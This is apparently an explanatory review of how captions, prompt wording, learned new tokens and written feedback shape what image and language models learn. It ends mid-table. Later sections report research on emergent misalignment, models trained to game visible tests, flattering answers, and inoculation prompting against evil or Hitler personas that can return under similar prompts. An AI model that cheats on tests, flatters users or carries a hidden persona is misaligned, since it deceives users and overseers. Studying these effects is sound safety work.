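Recaptioning means training on captions that a model generates for a collection's pictures, either instead of the original text or alongside it. On the 100,000 Flickr pictures, replacing each title with one BLIP caption raised accuracy from 34.7 to 54.8 per cent. Since the pictures were the same, the titles had been limiting accuracy. The gain was only 3 points with 500,000 pictures, and 0.6 points on Conceptual Captions, whose makers had kept just 0.2 per cent of the web captions they started with. Ten machine captions per picture were hardly better than five, and adding captioned pictures helped far more than adding more captions per picture.

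BLIP had already been trained on other captioned pictures, so some of this gain comes from people's earlier descriptions. Santurkar and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that used only the caption text. On the larger YFCC set, they used a simple classifier to keep only captions resembling those in COCO, which raised accuracy from 58.8 to 60.4 per cent. On COCO, they used the language model GPT-J to paraphrase each caption. Five paraphrases per caption raised accuracy from 57.5 to 58.9 per cent, a little over a third of the gain from five human captions, although the researchers describe it as more than half. Paraphrasing varies the wording but cannot restore anything the original caption left out.

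### Why a captioner repeats omissions

A captioning model learns to predict human captions, so it also learns how often people mention things. If it samples words in proportion to their probability, it will call yellow bananas yellow as rarely as people do, which was 5 per cent of the time in the earlier example. If it always chooses the likeliest wording, it will never write "yellow". For a concept with mention rate $m$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independently sampled captions mentions it is

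$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

With ten captions per picture, the chance that at least one mentions the concept is 40 per cent for the yellow bananas. It is only 1 per cent for a concept that appears in 0.1 per cent of captions, which is roughly the figure for position in LAION. Having the model write more captions does not change the share that contain the word.

Rare names can disappear when machine-written captions replace the originals. In the earlier imaginary collection, captions named the breed in 1,000 of the 5,000 labrador photographs. A captioner that always chose the most likely word would call all 5,000 animals dogs, and no example of "labrador" would remain. Conceptual Captions has a similar loss by design, because it replaces proper names with general terms, such as "Justin Timberlake" with "pop artist". Keeping the original caption alongside the machine's would preserve such names, but also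 the original's errors and irrelevant text.

Developers can prompt a captioning model to describe what people leave out, as with NegBench's generated captions about absent objects, but someone first has to notice what is missing. The model can also follow such prompts poorly, as GPT-4 did when prompted for counts and positions for LLaVA. Santurkar and colleagues tested only recognition, so the gains they found may not extend to counts or positions.

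### Learning from photographs without text

Image-only encoders long trailed CLIP as the visual component of chatbots, but they had also learned from fewer and different images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by using two billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data, to train CLIP models on the pairs and DINOv2-style models on the images alone. Both kinds of model ranged from one to seven billion parameters.

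The researchers froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model, and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. CLIP's average score on 16 benchmarks largely stopped improving beyond three billion parameters. The image-only Web-DINO models kept improving and overtook CLIP at five billion. This counts against the suggestion that no number of images can replace captions. That suggestion was based mainly on experiments with a much smaller network and at most two million pictures.

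The next table shows where encoders with two billion parameters differed. Each training run processed two billion examples, so the runs that used only a selection of the pictures repeated each picture.

| Encoder and training pictures | General | Knowledge | Vision-centred | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 |
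| Web-DINO, the 50.3% that contain text | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 |

At this size, Web-DINO trailed mainly at reading text and charts. Training it without captions on charts, tables and documents raised its score on these tasks above CLIP's, although CLIP was not trained on the same selection of pictures. The choice of pictures can therefore matter more than the presence of captions. Words still influenced that choice, because a vision-language model selected the pictures that contained text, and OpenAI had used text queries to gather the data that MetaCLIP imitates.

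Encoders trained with both objectives remain strong competitors. On 224-by-224-pixel pictures, SigLIP 2 scored 56.3 on the questions, compared with 55.2 for the largest Web-DINO and 54.8 for an existing MetaCLIP model. At higher resolutions, SigLIP 2 reached 62.0 and Web-DINO 59.9, even though Web-DINO's pictures were larger. Web-DINO was slightly better at outlining objects at the lower resolution. The models also differ in size and training: SigLIP 2 has about 400 million parameters and processed 45 billion training examples, while Web-DINO has seven billion parameters and processed eight billion examples. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the benefit of mixing objectives. The chest CT experiments provide more direct evidence of that benefit.

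Image-only training also has blind spots, which depend on the training task. When Fan and colleagues trained encoders to fill in hidden parts of the same pictures, the encoders did better than Web-DINO on text and charts but worse in the other categories. In the earlier comparison with captions, SimCLR's accuracy halved when cropping and resizing were the only changes the researchers made to its pictures.

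### Concepts that no word reaches

Like RAD-DINO, Web-DINO cannot match pictures with words until a later alignment step connects its embeddings to language. One method is to freeze the image encoder and train a text encoder on captioned pictures to match its embeddings. Fan and colleagues instead trained a language model to use the image embeddings.

Alignment should be easier if the image encoder already groups things much as language does. Fan and colleagues compared how Web-DINO, an image encoder, arranged pictures from Wikipedia with how a separate language model arranged their captions. The two arrangements became more similar as Web-DINO was trained on more pictures, even though the models were not trained together.

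But the captions used for alignment have the same gaps as other captions. If none of them mentions a chip, as in the earlier cup example, the model cannot learn from alignment which words describe the damage, even if the image encoder represents it clearly.

Even when an encoder and its captions share a concept, details the caption leaves out can lower the match between a picture and its text. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) splits CLIP's image embedding into separate components and trains a small network to choose which components to keep based on the caption. On artificial pictures of digits, the edited embedding kept the properties that the text named, while accuracy on the others fell close to chance. The original embedding still contains those other properties, so a different query can retrieve them, but only if there are words for them.

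### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose adding new words, or neologisms, to name both human and machine concepts. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words often fit a machine's concepts badly, and a machine may misunderstand ours. Using a new word also helps researchers remember that what a model treats as "sentiment" may differ from what people mean by it.

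The researchers largely accept that a long description in existing words can express almost anything, but they argue for new words because long descriptions are awkward to reuse and combine. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would find it hard to form "houseboat". Their argument is therefore more about efficient communication than about concepts that language cannot express.

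### How a model learns a new word

Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. For a word that controls length, it works as follows:

1. Add a token, here called *ensure-new*, and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
2. Put the token into ordinary requests, such as a recipe request that ends "*ensure-new* that the length of the response is at least 600 words".
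3. Pair each request with a preferred answer that meets the limit and a rejected answer that does not.
4. Adjust the token's embedding to favour the preferred answers, leaving every other number in the model unchanged.

The researchers used a loss that compares probabilities before and after training. Let $r(y)$ be the increase in the logarithm of answer $y$'s probability, $y_c$ the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. A loss of this kind has the form

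$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c)-r(y_r)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in probability count. The first term favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and the second makes the preferred answer more likely in its own right. At the start, both increases are zero and the loss is 1.39. With $\beta=1$, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss to 0.63.

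Gemma, the model in these experiments, never met the requested lengths on the test questions when the request used the ordinary word "ensure". It met them much more often when the request used the new token. The researchers trained a second token for diversity, using answers that a stronger model had written to differ from its earlier ones. Without this token, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Even 100 guesses found the number only about 20 per cent of the time, whereas ten random guesses would find it 69 per cent of the time. The diversity token made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

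English already has words for length and diversity, so these tokens improved the model's response to familiar concepts without adding unfamiliar ones. The method's main practical advantage is that the model's behavior is unchanged when a prompt does not contain the new word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that new tokens also outperformed LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, given the same data and training settings.

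### Whether the new words were necessary

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven kinds of answer, each with 2,100 examples based on 700 questions. They then asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and replaced the word in the prompt with that summary. They also tried single synonyms that the model suggested. In the table, 0 means the model's usual behaviour and 100 means behaviour that matches the training examples.

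| Type of answer | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Ordinary English descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, which supports the view that existing vocabulary is often enough. But the test made it easy for English descriptions to do well, because another model wrote the training answers by following English instructions such as "flatter the user".

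Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack" as a synonym. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". An existing word can therefore affect models in ways its dictionary meaning does not explain.

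Stronger evidence for new words came from a test using a concept that is hard to describe in a prompt, answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. Five examples in the prompt produced such answers 28 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a trained word. But the advantage over examples may depend on the model. In another test, ten examples in the prompt worked quite well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for the small Gemma model they worked much less well than a trained word.

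A new word also cannot give a frozen model every missing skill. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, cite earlier work showing that a task must not differ too much from what the model learned in its original training. They also tested the existing words "XOR" (an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ) and "XNOR" (which gives 1 when they match). Adding "XOR" to a prompt with three examples made models much more accurate, but adding "XNOR" did not help. They attribute the difference to exposure, because "XOR" is about 15 times as common in recent text. However, a written description of XNOR did not help either, so the models may find that operation harder whatever its name.

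### Chess concepts without names

Machines can also learn concepts that people lack. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its network using probes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have.

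They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with weaker sequences it had considered, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that separated them:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

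Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen and weaker sequences. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$ keeps most entries at zero, which favours a simple concept. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, a test that ruled out 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

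Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44, the last a gain of one puzzle. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 after.

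This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn such concepts from examples. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned its general style rather than the specific concepts. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about valuing space over material, but rejected it in a later puzzle on the same concept.

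### Choosing the examples

Schut and colleagues used puzzles because they had no shared words for the concepts. A new token also gets its meaning from examples, so its meaning depends on which examples people choose. If every flattering answer in the training set is also long, the token may come to mean "long" as well as "flattering".

To reduce this problem, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a token on about a thousand matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one shows the trait, so the topic cannot explain the difference. The answers can still differ in other ways, such as length or tone. In the experiment with Gemini's probabilities, asking for a more probable answer also produced a short one 63 per cent of the time. The researchers had deliberately trained words for related concepts together, and when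 they asked for numbers as well, the model did not simply shorten its answers.

*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a method that replaces each mention of a concept in a set of written definitions with a new token, then trains the token's embedding to predict the surrounding text. The method needs no example answers, but it requires people to have already defined the concept in words.

Researchers used the direction $v$ in AlphaZero to search thousands of positions for examples of a concept that nobody could name. A person who wants to teach a model an unnamed human concept usually has no such direction, so they have to recognise enough examples themselves. Captions are little help in finding those examples if the caption writers never noticed the concept.

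## When naming a trait in the prompt keeps the model from learning it

CLIP learns to match images with captions and captioning models learn to produce captions, so a word in a caption pushes these models to represent what the word names. Image generators and chatbots instead receive text as a prompt, and training adjusts only what they produce in response. Naming a property in the prompt can keep the model from learning that property.

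### Observed minus predicted

Suppose a chatbot's answers show some trait with probability $p$, which the model computes from an internal score $z$ as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $y$ be 1 if a training answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The usual loss is $-\log p$ in the first case and $-\log(1-p)$ in the second, and each training step pushes the score in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z} = y - p.$$

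The training signal is therefore what the data shows minus what the model predicted.

Suppose the chatbot answers in Spanish 10 per cent of the time, and a developer trains it on a Spanish answer. The training signal towards Spanish is strong, at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the developer first adds "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompt, that may raise the probability of a Spanish answer to 0.9. The signal then falls to 0.1, and the model learns much less from the same answer.

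A model that learns to write captions must predict the word for a trait. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.1 for a picture of a red backpack, and the caption contains "red", the error of 0.9 strengthens the link between the picture and the word.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls the effect of the prompt "explaining away" and measures it by how much the prompt raises an answer's log probability. If the prompt raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the effect is log 9, or about 2.2. But this measure only describes training with the prompt in place. Developers usually want to know how the model behaves once the prompt is removed, which depends on how much of the learning carries over.

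### A red backpack that comes out grey

People can teach an image generator a particular object from a few photographs, so that "a photo of backpack" produces their own backpack. The generator here is a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to a picture. Its loss is the squared error, so the signal is again the observed value minus the predicted one.

*CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a generator frozen and trains a second network to produce a small adjustment to it for each object or style. When all six captions of one backpack described it as red, the prompt "a photo of backpack" later produced a grey one. According to the researchers, the frozen generator already drew the right colour in response to "red", so the adjustment did not need to store it.

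To test this, they removed such attributes from the captions and retrained the model. They then used embeddings from DINO, an image-only encoder, to measure how closely new pictures resembled the original photographs.

| Concept | Captions that named the attribute | Change in similarity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Toy duck ("yellow rubber") | 4 of 4 | +0.124 |
| Backpack ("red") | 6 of 6 | +0.054 |
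| Cat ("fluffy") | 1 of 5 | −0.002 |
| Seven others (average) | none | +0.002 |

Similarity rose only where every caption had named the attribute, as the explanation predicts, and both gains are well above the roughly 0.009 that the researchers treat as noise. But the test covered only two concepts, with one training run for each set of captions. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because part of the adjustment applies only to the word for the object and doesn't change how the frozen generator handles "red".

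Gromski and colleagues also retrained a rival method, CIDM, on the shortened captions. Its average similarity over the ten concepts rose from 0.574 to 0.588 across three runs, which suggests the effect is not limited to their method. They did not report which concepts improved.

### Learning capitals without learning Spanish

In October 2025, two research groups described inoculation prompting, a technique that uses this effect deliberately. The developer instructs the model in the training prompts to show an unwanted trait, trains it on answers that show the trait, and then removes the instruction.

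In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it on school maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, aiming to teach the model one trait without the other. The table gives the percentage of ordinary requests on which Qwen2.5-7B, a small chatbot, later showed only one of the traits. In each cell, the first percentage is for the test prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the second is for the same prompt with "Be concise" added.

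| Training prompt | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Asks for Spanish | 35, 75 | 4, 0 |
| Asks for capitals | 0, 0 | 100, 96 |

With a neutral training prompt, the model learned to write in Spanish and in capitals together, and it rarely did one without the other. Naming one of these traits in the training prompt separated them, even though no training answer was in capitalised English or ordinary Spanish. The separation was less reliable when the training prompt named Spanish, and it depended on the wording of the test prompt.

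The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers. Without inoculation, it later used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts for the Spanish answers only, the model reliably answered in French after training.

Emergent misalignment occurs when a chatbot trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly malicious. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broader malice on three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

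### Which prompts work

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen 2 7B only on programming answers that cheated by returning the exact value a visible test expected. They tried four training prompts that asked for cheating, and each made the model cheat less afterwards than training without it. With two of the prompts, the model also wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, probably because the cheating answers still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

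Inoculation affected only what the prompt named. In another experiment, a small model learned from answers that praised the user and agreed with the user's solution. Prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions. Prompts stating that the user was right mostly did reduce the agreement. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same prompt with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

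If the observed-minus-predicted account is right, the best prompts should be those that already produce the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt produced the trait and how well it worked as an inoculation. They express the expected result as

$$\text{change without the prompt} = k\,(T^{*} - T_s),$$

where $T^{*}$ is the level of the trait in the training answers, $T_s$ is the level that the untrained model shows when given the prompt, and $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over to ordinary prompts. If $T^{*}$ is 1, $T_s$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 1, a trait that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.2. In a test with eight traits, such as brevity and optimism, $k$ was usually close to 1.

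The result, however, depends on whether the change carries over in probability or in odds. Suppose training continues until the prompted model shows the trait 99 per cent of the time, so that its odds rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99. If the same elevenfold rise carries over to the model without the prompt, the trait goes from 10 to 55 per cent, which is much weaker protection. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggested that inoculation can weaken as training goes on.

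Qwen 2 doesn't fit this account well, because none of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet they still helped keep it from learning to cheat. The prompts may have made cheating more likely, but still too rare to appear in samples. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for harmful advice also often failed to produce it, perhaps because the models refused. Telling the model to play a villain worked better.

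Tan and colleagues tested the role of prediction more directly by first training a model on a made-up association: to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German, but not in a model without that first training. A similar experiment with capital letters and Spanish gave less consistent results.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the training signal on answers from an "evil" persona. Before any training, prompts that asked for evil lowered the average loss on those answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. After training, models trained with neutral or random prompts were still 95 to 97 per cent as evil as an unprotected model. So changing the prompt between training and testing does not by itself keep a model from learning the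 trait.

The same study also shows that the simple account is incomplete. The inoculation prompts reduced the training signal almost to zero along a direction in the network's activity associated with evil. But when the researchers deleted that part of the signal from ordinary training, the model still became just as evil. Inoculation must therefore also change the signal in other ways.

### Wanted traits that disappear too

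A prompt that asks for one trait often makes related traits more likely too, so the model also learns less of those from training. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, brief answers with a prompt that asked for brevity, and it learned to be playful but became hardly any briefer. When the answers were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to sound empathetic, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy the researchers wanted to teach.

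Grant and colleagues found that suppressing one trait can weaken another, even when the two have no obvious connection. They trained a model on evil answers written in capitals and drew each prompt at random from a set of three. This cut the evil score from 91.9 to 31.5 out of 100, but it also cut the use of capitals from 99.4 to 54.8 per cent. A single fixed prompt almost completely kept the model from learning to be evil, but it also kept it from learning to write in capitals.

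One remedy is to name the trait only in the prompts of examples that show it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares naming the unwanted trait in every prompt with giving a neutral prompt to examples that lack it. Averaged over six experiments, the selective version left the model with more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one. In an experiment on poetic style, however, it left more of the unwanted trait. The method also requires someone to know which examples show the trait.

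### Traits that return with the prompt

A model that doesn't show a trait may still have learned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without an inoculation prompt in training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs.

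When the researchers restored that prompt, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly 100 per cent of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led the models to use the name again, although the rates varied greatly between runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for test prompts very close to the original.

This is compatible with the observed-minus-predicted account. Asking for an unexpected character does not make Hitler a likely choice, which left much of the signal in place, and the model could learn to connect the persona with the prompt. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues also fits the account. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they tested it with that prompt, 21.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model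 had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same prompt. GPT-4.1 could presumably predict its own answers more easily. However, one of the other models did not clearly benefit from training on its own answers.

A user could accidentally bring back an unwanted trait with a prompt that merely resembles the one from training. This risk matters beyond small experiments because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that similarity in the network's internal state is a better predictor of which prompts bring back a trait than similarity in wording, though only for two behaviours in one family of models.

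Learned tokens, which users cannot easily type, offer partial protection. In Africa and Holmes's main experiments, typing the trait's English name produced misaligned answers 12 to 32 per cent of the time after ordinary inoculation, but at most 8 per cent of the time when a learned token had replaced the name during inoculation. The method failed on two other tasks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating a prompt containing such a token often still produced the unwanted behaviour, much as CLIP returns dogs for "no dog".

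### The same idea as prompt and as target

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares putting an idea in training prompts with training a model to predict text that expresses it. The idea was that exploiting flaws in a task's scoring is compatible with good behaviour. When prompts presented such cheating as acceptable, models that learned to cheat were about as well aligned elsewhere as models that never had. Another model was first trained on invented documents expressing the idea. It stated the belief when questioned and maintained it in debate, but this did not prevent broader misalignment. The documents may have taught the model to describe cheating as acceptable without making it expect to cheat on later tasks.

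Text can also be both context and a training target. Grant and colleagues calculated the loss over the prompt as well as the answer, so their model also learned to predict the inoculation instruction. This made inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly than when the loss covered only the answer.

Anyone writing training text therefore needs to know what the model will have to predict. Every detail in the caption "a red backpack on a wooden chair" can help CLIP match it to the picture. For a generator that should learn this particular backpack, it is better to leave out "red" and keep "on a wooden chair", so that the generator does not learn the chair as part of the backpack. Gromski and colleagues followed this rule when they added 90 more concepts. Their captions described what varied between the photographs, such as the surroundings, and left out what stayed the same, such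 as colour and markings. Written feedback on a chatbot's answers can be either prompt or target, depending on how developers train with it.

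## What feedback in words teaches and misses

Written comments are one of four common ways to correct a chatbot. People can also write a better answer themselves (a demonstration), choose the better of two answers (a preference comparison), or write a list of criteria that another model uses to score each answer (a rubric).

Suppose a doctor is testing a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its facts are right, but its tone is condescending. This bothers her, although she has never named the problem.

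| Channel | What she supplies | What limits it | What happens to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete answer of her own | The model must work out which features of the answer matter | Her own tone is in the text, so the model can copy it |
| Comparison | A choice between two answers | At most one bit per choice, and nothing about qualities that both answers share | It can affect her choice if the answers differ in tone |
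| Comment | "You left out the maximum dose" | It covers only what she mentions | The comment conveys nothing about it |
| Rubric | Criteria such as "states the maximum dose" | It rewards only what the criteria list | A better tone earns nothing, so the tone may get worse |

A choice between two answers settles one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit, and usually less because people disagree. In a study of summaries described below, annotators made the same choice as the researchers 81 per cent of the time on selected examples. If the researchers were always right and mistakes were equally likely in either direction, each choice carried

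$$1 + 0.81\log_2 0.81 + 0.19\log_2 0.19 \approx 0.30 \ \text{bits.}$$

A comment can convey much more information than one of these choices. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely flaws conveys about ten bits, which would take at least 33 choices to match.

### Showing and telling

Experiments with human learners show that teaching through language depends on having the right words. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired teachers with learners in an online game where some coloured shapes earned a point and others lost one. Only the teacher could see the values, and only the learner could collect the shapes. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched.

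In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, learners who received messages ended up knowing the values of more kinds of object than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rule became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner whose teacher collected mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad.

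In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects earned points but not their colour, shape or fill, which their learners could still see. Chat teachers did much worse without these features, because they had to describe particular objects by position instead of stating a rule. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. In three quarters of them, the teacher simply earned the highest possible score, which doesn't require knowing what the good objects have in common.

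The doctor is in a similar position, since she can tell which answers are better without identifying what makes them better. But the learners in the game had only three features to consider, while two medical answers can differ in many more ways.

Even teachers who can see every feature leave things out. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), which used an earlier version of the game, many chat teachers named the most valuable objects at once but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar trade-off among artificial agents, with demonstrations working better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

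A demonstration also depends on the person's goal. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who completed a task on a grid of coloured tiles with people who were showing someone else how to do it. Those who were showing the task visited a greater variety of tiles and returned to earlier positions 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were just doing it. Records of people's ordinary work may therefore leave out things that a deliberate teacher would show.

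### Instructions, descriptions and silence

A teacher who uses language can say what to do or explain what makes a choice good. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this choice with 99 people who played guides to tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how much green adds to a mushroom's value. If the tourist will visit $H$ patches and the guide can see only the first, the value of a message is

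$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{later}},$$

where $U_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward in the first patch and $U_{\text{later}}$ is the average over patches the tourist might visit later. "Pick the spotted red one" may be ideal for the first patch but is useless in a patch that has none. A description of green mushrooms helps wherever they grow. As the formula predicts, people favoured instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when there would be more.

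The researchers then used these messages to teach simulated tourists. A tourist who took each message literally earned an average of 0.79 in later patches. One who also considered why the guide chose that message and how long a trip the guide had in mind earned 0.94. Most of the gain came from instructions.

Such a listener can also learn from what the guide does not say. Suppose the guide can state only one fact and says that green adds 1 to a mushroom's value. If blue subtracted 2, a warning about blue would probably have been more useful, so blue probably doesn't subtract that much. Treating unmentioned diseases as absent, as the radiology models did, relies on similar reasoning.

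This inference works only if the guide knew about the danger and considered mentioning it. The guides had studied the game beforehand and chose their messages from menus, so the experiment does not test what happens when nobody has noticed a quality. Assuming the wrong purpose also reduced what simulated tourists earned. Those that assumed the same trip length behind every message earned only 0.83 or 0.91.

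### Training on written comments

Most of the detailed evidence on training with comments is several years old. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used comments on summaries of Reddit posts to train GPT-3. Their method works as follows:

1. A model summarises a post, and a person comments on the summary's most important flaw.
2. The model writes five new versions in light of the comment and picks the one that seems to follow it best.
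3. Training makes that version more likely, given only the original post.

The prompt includes the comment when the model rewrites the summary, but not when the model is trained on the rewrite. If the comment stayed in the training prompt, the model could learn to make the improvement mainly when given such a comment, just as an inoculation prompt reduces how much a trained behavior appears without that prompt.

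The researchers also asked people how often the new version fixed the flaw that the comment identified.

| Summary | Fixed the most important flaw (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewritten without seeing the comment | 30.8 |
| Rewritten with the comment | 49.6 |
| Rewritten with the comment, best of five | 57.4 |
| Written from scratch by a person | 74.0 |

The comments clearly helped, but the model fixed almost a third of the flaws without them, which shows that it can also improve things a comment leaves out. Each comment covered only one flaw, so some of the improvements in the rewritten summaries were probably unrelated to the comments.

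After training on 5,000 rewritten summaries, the model beat human-written summaries 31.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on 5,000 human summaries did so 28.9 per cent of the time, so comments worked at least as well as demonstrations here. The researchers also trained a scoring model on people's choices between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the comment-trained model. The chosen summaries beat human-written ones 50.8 per cent of the time. Picking the best of 64 without any training on comments also beat every model that used comments or demonstrations alone, although writing 64 summaries takes much more computing than writing one.

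People ranking the summaries preferred the longest of the five rewritten versions to a randomly chosen one 65 per cent of the time, but preferred the version the model judged best only 56 per cent of the time. They evidently liked length or something that came with it, a preference nobody had asked the model to follow.

Later work automates the comments. *Align Anything* (2024) describes training one model to predict people's comments on answers, then using its comments to improve another model's answers. The commenting model is trained with the same loss as a captioning model, so it should also repeat people's omissions. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues instead combine comments with comparisons by asking people which example they prefer and which of its features they like. This helps explain a choice, but only in terms of the features listed in the question.

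### What comparisons teach without words

Suppose a model scores answers by adding up their qualities, with a weight $\beta_j$ for each quality $j$. Let $z_j$ be how much more of that quality the first answer has than the second. If the model predicts that people will choose the first answer with probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 when they do and 0 when they don't, each training step changes the weight in proportion to

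$$(y-p)\,z_j.$$

This is the observed-minus-predicted signal again, multiplied by the difference between the answers. If the two answers in every comparison are equally condescending, $z_j$ is always zero and the comparisons teach the model nothing about tone. If two qualities always occur together, the comparisons can't show which one people care about, and both get credit.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find such qualities without deciding in advance what to look for. They computed the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair and trained a network to reconstruct each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words. They also measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

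The table gives examples. LMArena is a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, and the others are widely used collections of human choices.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
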